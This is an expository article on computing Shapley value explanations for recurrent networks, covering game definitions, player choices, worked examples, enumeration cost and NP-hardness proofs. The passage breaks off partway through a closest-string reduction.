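# Shapley value explanations of recurrent neural networks: computational hardness, approximations and their accuracy

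## Recurrent networks and Shapley values

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time, passing a running summary of the earlier steps, called its hidden state, to the next step. Banks use recurrent networks to score account activity for fraud, and other uses include forecasting, speech recognition and translation. The output depends on every step of the sequence, and nobody can read directly from the weights which steps mattered for a particular output.

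A Shapley value explanation gives each part of the input a number that represents its share of the output. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. It averages the effect of each part over every subset of the other parts, and the number of subsets doubles with each step added to the sequence. For some recurrent networks, exact computation is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. People therefore use approximations, which are useful roughly to the extent that they agree with the exact values. But a network has exact Shapley values only after someone has decided what the parts of its input are and what it means to remove one, and neither decision is obvious for a network with a memory.

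### From one step to the next

Let the input be a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_T$, where each $x_t$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. One time step with all its features is an *event*. For a bank, an event might be a login or a transfer, with features such as the amount, the location and the client's age. A plain recurrent network with ReLU units computes

$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1}+U x_t+b)$$

from a fixed starting state $h_0$. The function ReLU replaces negative entries with zero and leaves the others alone. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$, and the network uses the same ones at every step. A final layer turns the last hidden state into the output, for instance $f(x)=O^\top h_T$. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, study a version for sequences of symbols. Each symbol $\sigma$ has its own vector $v_\sigma$,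 which takes the place of $Ux_t+b$, and the network outputs 1 if $O^\top h_T\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise.

The first event affects the output only through $T-1$ further updates. During training, the error signal passes backwards through the same updates and tends to vanish or explode, so plain networks have trouble learning from the distant past. One simple remedy, from *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (2015), is to initialize $W$ to the identity matrix or a scaled copy of it, so that at the start of training the state passes from step to step more or less intact.

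The more common remedy is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which adds a separate store, the memory cell $c_t$. In the standard form that Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, describe, and with the usual tanh as squashing function, one step is

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t&=\tanh(W_z x_t+U_z h_{t-1}+b_z)\\
i_t&=\sigma(W_i x_t+U_i h_{t-1}+b_i)\\
f_t&=\sigma(W_f x_t+U_f h_{t-1}+b_f)\\
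o_t&=\sigma(W_o x_t+U_o h_{t-1}+b_o)\\
c_t&=i_t\odot z_t+f_t\odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each entry to a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $z_t$ is the candidate new content. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory cell $c_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory cell passes into $h_t$. Because new content is added to the old, an early event can weigh as much as a recent one as long as the forget gate stays close to 1. Arras and colleagues point out that in standard recurrent networks, recent inputs get more of the credit during training. An LSTM passes both $h_t$ and $c_t$ to the next step, so any method that freezes or alters "the hidden state" of an LSTM must handle both.

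*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has no separate memory cell. The GRU mixes the old state with a newly computed candidate, $h_t=u_t\odot h_{t-1}+(1-u_t)\odot\tilde h_t$, where the gate $u_t$ sets the proportions.

### The Shapley formula and its axioms

A game, in this branch of mathematics, is a rule $v$ that gives a number $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$, that is, to every subset of a set $N$ of $n$ players. When player $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the number changes by $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of these changes:

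$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the weight of $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ satisfy this, because the members of $S$ can arrive in any order before $i$ and the remaining players in any order after. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is therefore the marginal contribution of $i$ averaged over all orders. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives this as an equivalent description of the value.

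Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) use the same picture in *TempShap* to prove that the Shapley values sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Along any single order, each player contributes the coalition's number after joining minus the number before. When these contributions are added, the intermediate numbers cancel, leaving only the last number minus the first. This sum is the same for every order, so averaging over orders doesn't change it.

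This property, called efficiency, is one of four axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state them for games with $v(\varnothing)=0$ in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods. Without that restriction, the axioms are as follows.

- Efficiency: the values sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$.
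- Null player: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i=0$.
- Linearity: the values of the game $\alpha v_1+\beta v_2$ are $\alpha$ times the values of $v_1$ plus $\beta$ times the values of $v_2$.

No other way of assigning values satisfies all four. The argument is short, and its building blocks are useful later. For a set of players $A$, the unanimity game $u_A$ pays 1 to any coalition that contains all of $A$ and 0 to every other. Players outside $A$ are null players and get nothing. Players inside $A$ are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency together give each of them $1/|A|$. Now any game with $v(\varnothing)=0$ is a weighted sum of unanimity games, in exactly one way, and linearity fixes the values of the sum. (A nonzero $v(\varnothing)$ does no harm: subtracting a constant from every $v(S)$ leaves all marginal contributions as they were.)

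According to Sobolev's encyclopedia article *Shapley value*, Shapley listed only three axioms, since his efficiency axiom also covered null players. It requires that if the value of every coalition $S$ depends only on its members in $T$, so that $v(S)=v(S\cap T)$, then the members of $T$ share exactly $v(T)$. Adding a null player to $T$ does not change $v(T)$, so that player's share must be zero. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which named Shapley explanations of models SHAP, derives the same formula from a different set of properties.

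### Three ways to remove an input

The uniqueness theorem applies to a game that has already been defined. A network is a function of complete sequences and does not define an output for a subset of a sequence's events. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that models "are not coalitional games by default". A recurrent network could run on a shorter sequence with some events removed, but this would also move every earlier event closer to the end. The usual games keep the length fixed and replace the missing events with substitute values.

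Write $x_S$ for the inputs that the coalition keeps and $\bar S$ for the players outside it. The baseline game fills the gaps from one fixed reference sequence $x'$, such as all zeros or the averages of the training data:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{\bar S}).$$

The interventional game draws a sequence $z$ from a distribution $D$, fills the gaps from it without regard to the inputs kept, and averages the output over many such draws:

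$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S;\,z_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional game also averages over $D$, but only over sequences that agree with the inputs kept:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\bigl[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Sundararajan and Najmi note that, by linearity, the interventional values are the average of the baseline values over references drawn from $D$. If $D$ contains a single sequence, the interventional game is the baseline game. If the inputs are independent under $D$, knowing $x_S$ gives no information about the other inputs, so the interventional and conditional games are the same. Inputs in real sequences are seldom independent. For example, the temperature at noon is a good predictor of the temperature at one o'clock, but an interventional draw can combine a summer morning with a winter afternoon.

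Researchers have disagreed from the start about which game is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values through the conditional game, found it hard to compute, and suggested assuming independence as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that this approximation was the correct notion, because dropping an input is an intervention on the model and not an observation about the world. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argued instead that ignoring dependence can produce very wrong explanations even of a linear model, and set out to estimate the conditional values without assuming independence. The same network and input can have quite different Shapley values under different games.

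An "exact value" is the Shapley value of one stated game, computed from all coalitions with no sampling error. The game usually assigns each coalition the network's output, but it can assign another quantity. Zhao and colleagues use the negative squared error of a forecast, $-(Y-\hat Y_S)^2$, where $\hat Y_S$ is the forecast from the inputs in $S$. An input then has a positive value if it made the forecast more accurate, which can be known only after the true outcome $Y$ is observed.

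### Events, features and cells

Arrange the input as a matrix $X$ with one row per feature and one column per event. The players can be the columns, the rows or the single entries, which is to say the events, the features over the whole sequence, or the *cells*, each of them one feature at one time step. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, a method for explaining recurrent networks, write the altered input for each choice. Let $B$ be a matrix of substitute values, let the vector $z$ have a 1 for every player in the coalition and a 0 for every other, and let $D_z$ be the diagonal matrix with $z$ on its diagonal. Then the network receives

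- $XD_z+B(I-D_z)$ when the players are events,
- $D_zX+(I-D_z)B$ when they are features,
- $X\odot Z+B\odot(J-Z)$ when they are cells, where $Z$ is a whole matrix of zeros and ones and $J$ is all ones.

Event values identify the time steps that influenced a prediction, and feature values identify the measurements that did. Cell values identify the measurement and its time step together, but they require many more players. One of the forecasting tasks that Zhao and colleagues use has 24 hourly steps of 14 weather measurements, which makes 24 players for event values, 14 for feature values and 336 for cell values.

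Whatever the players are, the network receives $X$ when all of them are present and $B$ when none are, so by efficiency all three sets of values have the same total. However, as Zhao and colleagues warn, the cell values of a feature, summed over time, do not in general equal its feature value, because a feature player brings in all its cells together while cell players can come in separately. Suppose that two features $a$ and $b$ run over two events, that the output is the product $a_1a_2b_1$, and that every input is 1 with baseline 0. The output is nonzero only when all three cells are present, so in the game between cells each has an exact Shapley value of $1/3$, and the values for $a$ sum to $2/3$. In the game between whole features, $a$ and $b$ are both needed, so each has an exact Shapley value of $1/2$.

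### A network with three events

A very small network is enough to see every part of the calculation. It has one hidden number, and its recurrent weight is 1:

$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(h_{t-1}+x_t-\tfrac12\bigr),\qquad h_0=0,\qquad f(x)=h_3.$$

The input is $(1,1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0,0)$. Each event has a single feature, so each event is one cell. The state goes up by $1/2$ when the input is 1 and down by $1/2$ when it is 0, but it cannot fall below zero. There are eight coalitions, each requiring one run.

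| Events kept | Sequence | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3=v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0,1,0) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 | (1,1,0) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | (1,0,1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3 | (0,1,1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (1,1,1) | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |

With three players, the formula gives weight $1/3$ to the empty coalition, $1/6$ to each coalition of one and $1/3$ to the coalition of two. For event 2 that means

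$$\phi_2=\tfrac13(0-0)+\tfrac16\bigl(\tfrac12-0\bigr)+\tfrac16\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac13\bigl(\tfrac32-\tfrac12\bigr)=\tfrac12.$$

The same sum gives $\phi_1=1/4$ and $\phi_3=3/4$. Going through the six orders of arrival leads to the same place:

| Order | Event 1 adds | Event 2 adds | Event 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
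| 2, 3, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Every row sums to $3/2$, which is the output on the full input minus the output on the baseline. A single row is a poor estimate of the averages, though, because event 2 adds between 0 and 1 depending on which events came before it.

The unanimity games explain why the values come out as they do. The table of runs is equal to

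$$v=\tfrac12u_{\{3\}}+\tfrac12u_{\{1,2\}}+\tfrac12u_{\{2,3\}}.$$

Event 3 contributes $1/2$ alone, because nothing comes after it to reduce its effect. Events 1 and 2 add another $1/2$ only if both are present, because the effect of either one by itself fades to zero by the end. Events 2 and 3 likewise add $1/2$ as a pair. Splitting each pair's contribution equally gives the Shapley values $(1/4,1/2,3/4)$. The *interaction order* of an effect is the number of players whose joint presence produces it when no smaller subset of them does. In this game, no effect has an order above two.

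All the interaction comes from the ReLU. Without it, the output would be $x_1+x_2+x_3-3/2$, and each event would get a Shapley value of 1. The ReLU causes three identical inputs to get three different values. This doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, because events 1 and 3 are not interchangeable ($v(\{1\})=0$, while $v(\{3\})=1/2$).

These are baseline values, and another game would generally give different ones. Suppose the data consisted of $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, equally often. For the coalition of event 3 alone, the baseline game gives $1/2$. The interventional game averages the network's outputs on $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$, which gives 1. The conditional game averages only over sequences in the data with a 1 in third place. The only such sequence is $(1,1,1)$, so the value is $3/2$.

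### Why the hidden state cannot stand in for the past

Many explanation tools require a single input vector and are not designed for sequences. The last step of a recurrent network seems to provide such a vector, because the output there depends only on the current event $x_T$ and the previous state $h_{T-1}$. Bento and colleagues examine two shortcuts based on this and reject both.

One shortcut is to freeze $h_{T-1}$ at its actual value and vary only the features of the current event, as a study of deaths in intensive care did to explain its network. But the frozen state is the same in every coalition, so it cancels from every marginal contribution. The effect of past events is already included in $v(\varnothing)$, and by efficiency the Shapley values add up only to the remainder. In the three-event network, the frozen state is $h_2=1$. The output is $1/2$ with the last event replaced by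 0 and $3/2$ with it restored, so event 3 gets a value of 1. Events 1 and 2 get 0, although their exact Shapley values add up to $3/4$, half of the total. The value of 1 is event 3's marginal contribution to the coalition $\{1,2\}$, and the calculation omits its contributions to the other three coalitions.

On real data, an explanation that considers only the current input can miss most of what drives the score. Bento and colleagues explained a GRU-based network that detects bank account takeovers, treating every event as a potential player. For sequences that the network flagged as fraud, they estimated that the current event accounted for 41% of the score on average and earlier events for 59%. In one sequence of 286 events with a score of 0.84, the current transfer had a value of 0.001, while a change to the account's settings four events earlier had a value of 0.48. These values are estimates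 from sampled coalitions, but the sampling error would have to be enormous for the current transfer alone to explain the score.

The other shortcut treats the past as a single player, the hidden state, alongside the features of the current event. When this player is absent, a reference state replaces it, such as the one the network reaches on baseline events. In the three-event network, the reference state is 0. The hidden state alone gives an output of $1/2$, event 3 alone gives $1/2$, and the two together give $3/2$, so each has a Shapley value of $3/4$. The values now add up to the full output, but they no longer show that event 2 mattered twice as much as event 1.

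No division of the $3/4$ based on the hidden state can recover that fact, because different histories can end in the same state. The input $(0,\tfrac32,1)$ also reaches $h_2=1$ and then the output $3/2$, so its two-player game is identical to the one for $(1,1,1)$. Yet its first event equals the baseline and has an exact Shapley value of zero. It is also partly a coincidence that the merged player's $3/4$ matches the sum of the values of events 1 and 2. If the output were the product of the three events, each would get $1/3$ and the first two together $2/3$, but a player that merged them would get $1/2$.

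Bento and colleagues instead alter the input sequence and recompute the network's hidden states. Each event, feature or cell can then be a separate player. But changing an early event changes every hidden state after it, so a new coalition generally requires rerunning the network from the first altered event to the end of the sequence.

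## How many model evaluations an exact explanation needs

A game with $n$ players has $2^n$ coalitions, because each player is either in or out. A sequence of $T$ events with $d$ features each has $2^T$ coalitions of events, $2^d$ coalitions of features and $2^{Td}$ coalitions of cells, so the choice of players greatly affects the amount of computation. In the weather data that Zhao and colleagues use, with 24 hourly events of 14 features, there are 16,384 coalitions of features, about 17 million coalitions of events and $2^{336}$ coalitions of cells, a number with 102 digits.

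### One run per coalition

Computing every marginal contribution in the Shapley formula from scratch takes even more runs than there are coalitions. Each of the $n$ players has $2^{n-1}$ marginal contributions, and each contribution takes two runs, for a total of $n2^n$. Most of these runs are repeats. In the three-event network, for example, the calculations for all three events use $v(\{2\})$.

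A program that stores each output needs only one run per coalition. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which divides the change between two bank forecasts among the inputs that changed, gives a maximum of $2^k$ runs for $k$ inputs, followed by $k2^{k-1}$ subtractions between stored outputs. If the two forecasts already exist, they supply the outputs for the full and empty coalitions, and $2^k-2$ runs remain. With ten inputs, there are 1,024 coalitions, compared with 3.6 million orders of arrival.

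Storing outputs removes the repeats, but it can't remove any of the distinct runs. The output $v(S)$ enters the Shapley value of player $i$ with the weight

$$\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\ \text{ if } i\in S,\qquad -\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\ \text{ if } i\notin S,$$

and neither weight is ever zero. If the output for a single coalition changes, the value of every player changes with it.

A player whose real value equals its substitute has no effect on any run, so it is a null player and can be left out of the count, which reduces the number of evaluations. The SHAP library's documentation accordingly gives the limit of its exact method in terms of the features that "vary from the background".

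### From coalitions to running time

In the baseline game, each coalition takes one run. The interventional game takes $m$ runs, one for each background sequence that supplies substitutes, for every coalition except the full one. Chen and colleagues note that the background can be the whole training set but is more often a moderate number of samples. The conditional game first requires estimating a separate distribution of the missing inputs for each coalition, which may take more work than the runs.

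A run is itself a chain of $T$ state updates. Exact event values therefore take about $mT2^T$ updates, with $m=1$ for the baseline game. To turn this into time, one needs a speed. Zhao and colleagues report 111,000 model evaluations in half a second on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, for an LSTM with 32 hidden units and sequences of 24 steps. That is roughly 200,000 evaluations per second, or five million state updates. At that speed, the exact event values for a single output would take this long:

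| Events | Coalitions | Time with one baseline | Time with 100 background sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 50 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | 360 years | 36,000 years |
| 139 | $7.0\times10^{41}$ | $6\times10^{29}$ years | $6\times10^{31}$ years |

An LSTM with 32 units is tiny, so most networks in use would take longer than these times. Some sequences are also much longer, such as the bank-account sequence, whose 286 events are more than twice as many as in the last row. Hardware a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more events in the same time. For the 336 weather cells, the same card would need about $2\times10^{88}$ years with one baseline.

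The factor $T$ looks like the most promising one to target. A run normally computes its $T$ updates one after another, but *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) treats them as one system of equations. It starts from a guess at every hidden state and improves all the states together with Newton's method, which replaces the nonlinear system with a linear one in each round. This linear system is a linear recurrence, which can run in about $\log_2 T$ parallel stages because matrix products can be grouped in any way. For the paper's modified GRU and LSTM networks, three rounds were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a naive step-by-step version. The dissertation *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) extends the approach to recurrent models in general, provided their dynamics are predictable (roughly, non-chaotic), with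 a number of stages that grows as $(\log T)^2$.

These parallel methods make a single run faster but require more arithmetic, and they don't reduce the number of coalitions. They probably speed up exact enumeration only slightly, because a graphics card with millions of coalitions to evaluate can process thousands at once, which leaves little idle capacity for parallelizing each run.

### What shared hidden states save

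A better way to reduce the factor $T$ is to reuse hidden states. The hidden state after event $t$ depends only on the first $t$ events, so two coalitions that match on those events reach the same state, which needs to be computed only once.

Picture the coalitions as a branching tree. At each event, the network receives either the real event or its substitute, so the number of branches doubles. There are two different first steps, four different second steps, and $2^t$ different steps at event $t$. Each needs one state update, which makes

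$$2+4+\dots+2^T=2^{T+1}-2$$

updates altogether. Running each coalition from the start takes $T2^T$. The ratio is very close to $T/2$.

In the three-event network, the eight runs contain 24 updates, but only 14 of them are different: two at the first event, four at the second and eight at the third. With 20 events, sharing states so that each different update is computed only once reduces the number of updates by a factor of 10, and the four seconds in the table become 0.4. With 50 events the factor is 25, which reduces 360 years to 14. This hardly changes what is feasible, because it only raises the number of events that can be handled in one day on the same card from 33 to 37.

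The saving doesn't require much memory. A program can follow one branch to the end, back up to the last fork and take the other side, storing only the states along the current branch. SHAP's exact method already goes through coalitions in Gray code order, where each coalition differs from the previous one by a single player. If the last event switches most often, and the network restarts from whichever event switched, the total number of network steps is again exactly $2^{T+1}-2$. On a graphics card, following one branch at a time would waste most of the hardware, so a practical program would advance many branches together, which requires storing more states.

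How much sharing helps depends on the players. When they are features, adding one changes the input from the first event onwards, so different coalitions seldom have any states in common and the number of updates stays near $T2^d$. When they are cells, each event multiplies the number of branches by $2^d$ instead of 2, so nearly all the updates fall on the last event and the total is only slightly more than one update per coalition. Sharing therefore reduces the number of updates by a factor of almost $T$. For the weather cells, this means dividing a number with more than a hundred digits by about 24.

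To share states, a program needs the network's hidden state as well as its output. The TimeSHAP code from Bento and colleagues requires only a function that takes sequences and returns scores, but the function can also return the hidden state. The documentation strongly recommends this because it has "a very high impact" on speed. Language models allow similar reuse. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) adds different combinations of clarifications after the same question, so the software that runs the model can store its intermediate results for the question and process only the clarifications each time.

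### Where exact enumeration stops in practice

According to its documentation, SHAP's exact method works well for fewer than about 15 features. Fifteen players have 32,768 coalitions, so a budget of 32,000 coalitions covers all those among 14 players but not quite all those among 15. The same budget covers 0.2% of the coalitions among 24 events and about one in 35 billion among 50.

The limit of fifteen inputs is a rule of thumb for models of unknown speed, and exact computation can handle more with a small recurrent network. For the 24 events of a weather window, sharing states reduces the work to 34 million updates. At five million updates per second, each forecast takes about seven seconds with one baseline, or 11 minutes with 100 background sequences. Someone who wants event values for a few hundred forecasts from such a network can therefore compute them exactly.

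Zhao and colleagues had to shrink the problem to six time steps of two features to check their estimates of cell values against exact ones. This gives 12 cells and 4,096 coalitions. Enumeration can produce exact values only for games of about this size or somewhat larger, so it cannot directly test approximations on long sequences, where people most need them.

### Querying a network and reading its weights

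The methods described so far are *model-agnostic*, meaning they run the network on chosen inputs and record the outputs without looking at the weights. The same code can therefore explain any model, including one that its owner will not disclose. But these methods cannot rule out unexpected outputs for coalitions they have not tried.

A small recurrent network shows how bad this can get. Let every real input be 1 and every baseline input 0, so that each coalition gives the network a different string of $T$ zeros and ones. Such a string is also a number $k$ written in binary. Now fix a whole number $s$ from 0 to $2^T-1$ and build a network with four hidden units, all starting at 0:

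$$\begin{aligned}
p_t&=\mathrm{ReLU}(2p_{t-1}+x_t)\\
q_t&=\mathrm{ReLU}(2p_{t-1}+x_t-s+1)\\
r_t&=\mathrm{ReLU}(2p_{t-1}+x_t-s)\\
w_t&=\mathrm{ReLU}(2p_{t-1}+x_t-s-1)\\
f(x)&=q_T-2r_T+w_T
\end{aligned}$$

The first unit converts the string from binary to a number $k$, and the other three compare $k$ with $s$. If $k=s$, then $q_T=1$ and the other two are 0, so the network outputs 1. If $k<s$, all three are 0, and if $k>s$, they cancel, so the output is 0 in both cases. The network therefore outputs 1 for exactly one coalition and 0 for all the others.

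A query-only method gets only zeros until it queries the right coalition. After $2^T-1$ zeros, it still cannot determine whether the last coalition gives 1 or the network always outputs 0, and the Shapley values differ between the two cases. Anyone who can read the network's weights can take $s$ from the bias of the third unit and write it in binary, which identifies the coalition. The weights for $v(S)$ given above then give the Shapley values without running the network.

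Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, use a game of this kind, zero everywhere except perhaps at one coalition, to argue that a small relative error is hard to guarantee. A small additive error is easier to achieve in such a game. Suppose there are 20 events and the special coalition contains ten of them. Each event then has a value of plus or minus $1/1{,}847{,}560$. A method that reports zero for every event has a relative error of 100%, yet each value is off by less than a millionth of the network's output range. So the argument rules out computing exact values from fewer queries, but not estimating them to within a small additive error from a sample of coalitions.

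For some models, exact Shapley values take little computation if the model's structure is known. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, Chen and colleagues give the interventional value of feature $i$ as $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average over the background. This takes one multiplication per feature. For decision trees, an algorithm called Interventional TreeSHAP finds exact values in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of background samples, because each leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) introduces a neural network designed so that a single forward pass produces both the output and its exact Shapley values. This does not help explain a network that has already been trained in the usual form.

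Knowing a network's weights does not guarantee a faster way to compute its Shapley values. The four-unit network could be worked out from its weights only because its construction was so simple. Musco and Witter point out that their game stays hard even when the rule $v$ is an openly specified logic circuit, because deciding whether any coalition gives a nonzero output is then the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Marzouk and colleagues measure the work of computing Shapley values against the size of the model's description, so the algorithm is given every weight. They still find the problem NP-hard for ReLU recurrent networks.

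## Why exact values are NP-hard for ReLU recurrent networks

The number of coalitions alone does not make exact Shapley values hard to compute, since a linear model with just as many coalitions needs only one multiplication per input. A proof of hardness has to rule out every fast method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can do this outright for problems of this kind, so the proofs show instead that a fast method for exact Shapley values would also give fast methods for other problems, for which none has been found in decades.

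### NP, coNP and #P

In complexity theory, a method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class P contains the yes/no questions that a fast method can answer. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that a fast method can check. One example is the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Anyone can check a proposed split by adding up both groups, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one whenever it exists. The class coNP contains the questions where every "no" has a short proof that a fast method can check. "Is there no equal split?" belongs to coNP, because a single equal split proves that the answer is no.

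A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and coNP-hard if the same is true of coNP. The difference hardly affects running time here, because a method that answers a question also answers its negation. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as anything in NP, and most theorists believe it is much harder.

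An NP-hard problem has no fast method unless P = NP. Almost everyone in the field believes that P ≠ NP, but nobody has publicly proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

### Shapley values and the average output

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, for independent inputs, exact Shapley values are as hard to compute as the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor. The difficulty therefore depends on the expected output rather than on the number of coalitions. The interventional and conditional games are the same when inputs are independent, so the theorem covers both.

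One direction follows from efficiency: anyone who has the values can run the model once on $x$ and find the expected output by subtraction.

The other direction takes more work. Choose a number $q$ between 0 and 1. Let each event other than $i$ keep its real value with probability $q$, and otherwise take a random draw from its own distribution. The events are still independent, so a method for computing expected outputs still applies. Use it twice, once with event $i$ at its real value and once with event $i$ drawn at random. With $n$ players, the difference between the two results is

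$$g(q)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-1-|S|}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

This is a polynomial in $q$ of degree at most $n-1$, so its values at $n$ different points determine it completely. Its average over all $q$ from 0 to 1 is exactly $\phi_i$, because

$$\int_0^1 q^{s}(1-q)^{n-1-s}\,dq=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!},$$

which is the weight that the Shapley formula gives to a coalition of size $s$. So $2n$ expected outputs are enough for one Shapley value, even though the sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms. (Van den Broeck and colleagues solve a system of linear equations for the total value of the coalitions of each size, which comes to the same thing.)

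In the three-event network from earlier, with $i=3$ and the baseline value 0 in place of every "random draw", the expected output is $(1+q+q^2)/2$ when event 3 is real and $q^2/2$ when it is at its baseline. The difference is $(1+q)/2$, and its average over $q$ is $3/4$, the exact value of event 3.

By the theorem, Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and weighted sums of trees, because the expected outputs of these models are easy to compute. Computing them for logistic regression or neural networks with sigmoid units is #P-hard, even when every input is an independent coin flip. Logistic regression has the same coalitions as linear regression and differs only in passing the sum through a sigmoid, so the added difficulty comes from the sigmoid rather than the number of coalitions.

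Independence between the inputs is essential. Van den Broeck and colleagues also show that conditional Shapley values are NP-hard to compute even for a model that outputs one of its inputs, if all the other inputs depend on that one. Interventional values for the same model are trivial to compute, because the copied input receives the entire attribution.

### Closest strings and interventional values

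For a recurrent network that outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject), the expected output under uniformly random symbols is the share of all sequences that the network accepts. Marzouk and colleagues build their first proof on this. Efficiency gives

$$\text{share accepted}=f(x)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\phi_t,$$

so the exact interventional values of one sequence, plus one run of the network, reveal whether the network accepts any sequence at all. Even a program that could only say whether a Shapley value exceeds a chosen threshold would be enough, because repeated halving would narrow each value down to an exact fraction.

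The remaining step is to show that it is hard to tell whether a ReLU network accepts any input. The proof uses the closest string problem, which is to decide, given $m$ strings of length $T$ and a number $k$, whether some string differs from each of them in at most $k$ positions. The number of positions in which two strings differ is their Hamming distance. Li and Ma, in *On The Closest String and Substring Problems*, trace the problem to coding theory and describe it as NP-hard. *An Optimal Algorithm for Binary Closest String* (2026) notes that it stays NP-hard when every symbol is 0 or 1.

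For the strings 000, 011 and 101 with $k=1$, the only solution is 001, which differs from each of them in exactly one position. If 110 is added to the list, there is no solution, because 001 differs from 110 in all three positions.

A recurrent network can measure Hamming distance, but there is an obstacle. It applies the same weights at every step, so it has no direct way of knowing which position it has reached. The construction gets around this with a chain of units that pass a count along, one unit per step. For a reference string $w$, write $[x_t\neq w_l]$ for 1 if the symbols differ and 0 if they match. Then

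$$\begin{aligned}
a^{1}_t&=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl([x_t\neq w_1]\bigr)\\
a^{l}_t&=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(a^{l-1}_{t-1}+[x_t\neq w_l]\bigr)\qquad 1<l<T\\
a^{T}_t&=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(a^{T-1}_{t-1}+[x_t\neq w_T]-k\,c_{t-1}\bigr)\\
c_t&=c_{t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

where $c_0=1$ and all other units start at 0. Every unit compares every symbol with its own letter of $w$, so most of the numbers in the chain are meaningless most of the time. But unit 1 is correct after the first event, unit 2 after the second, and so on, and each correct number depends only on the one before. After the last event, the last unit holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(d-k)$, where $d$ is the Hamming distance between the input and $w$. With $w=011$, $k=1$ and the input 001, the numbers that matter are 0, then 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+0-1)=0$.

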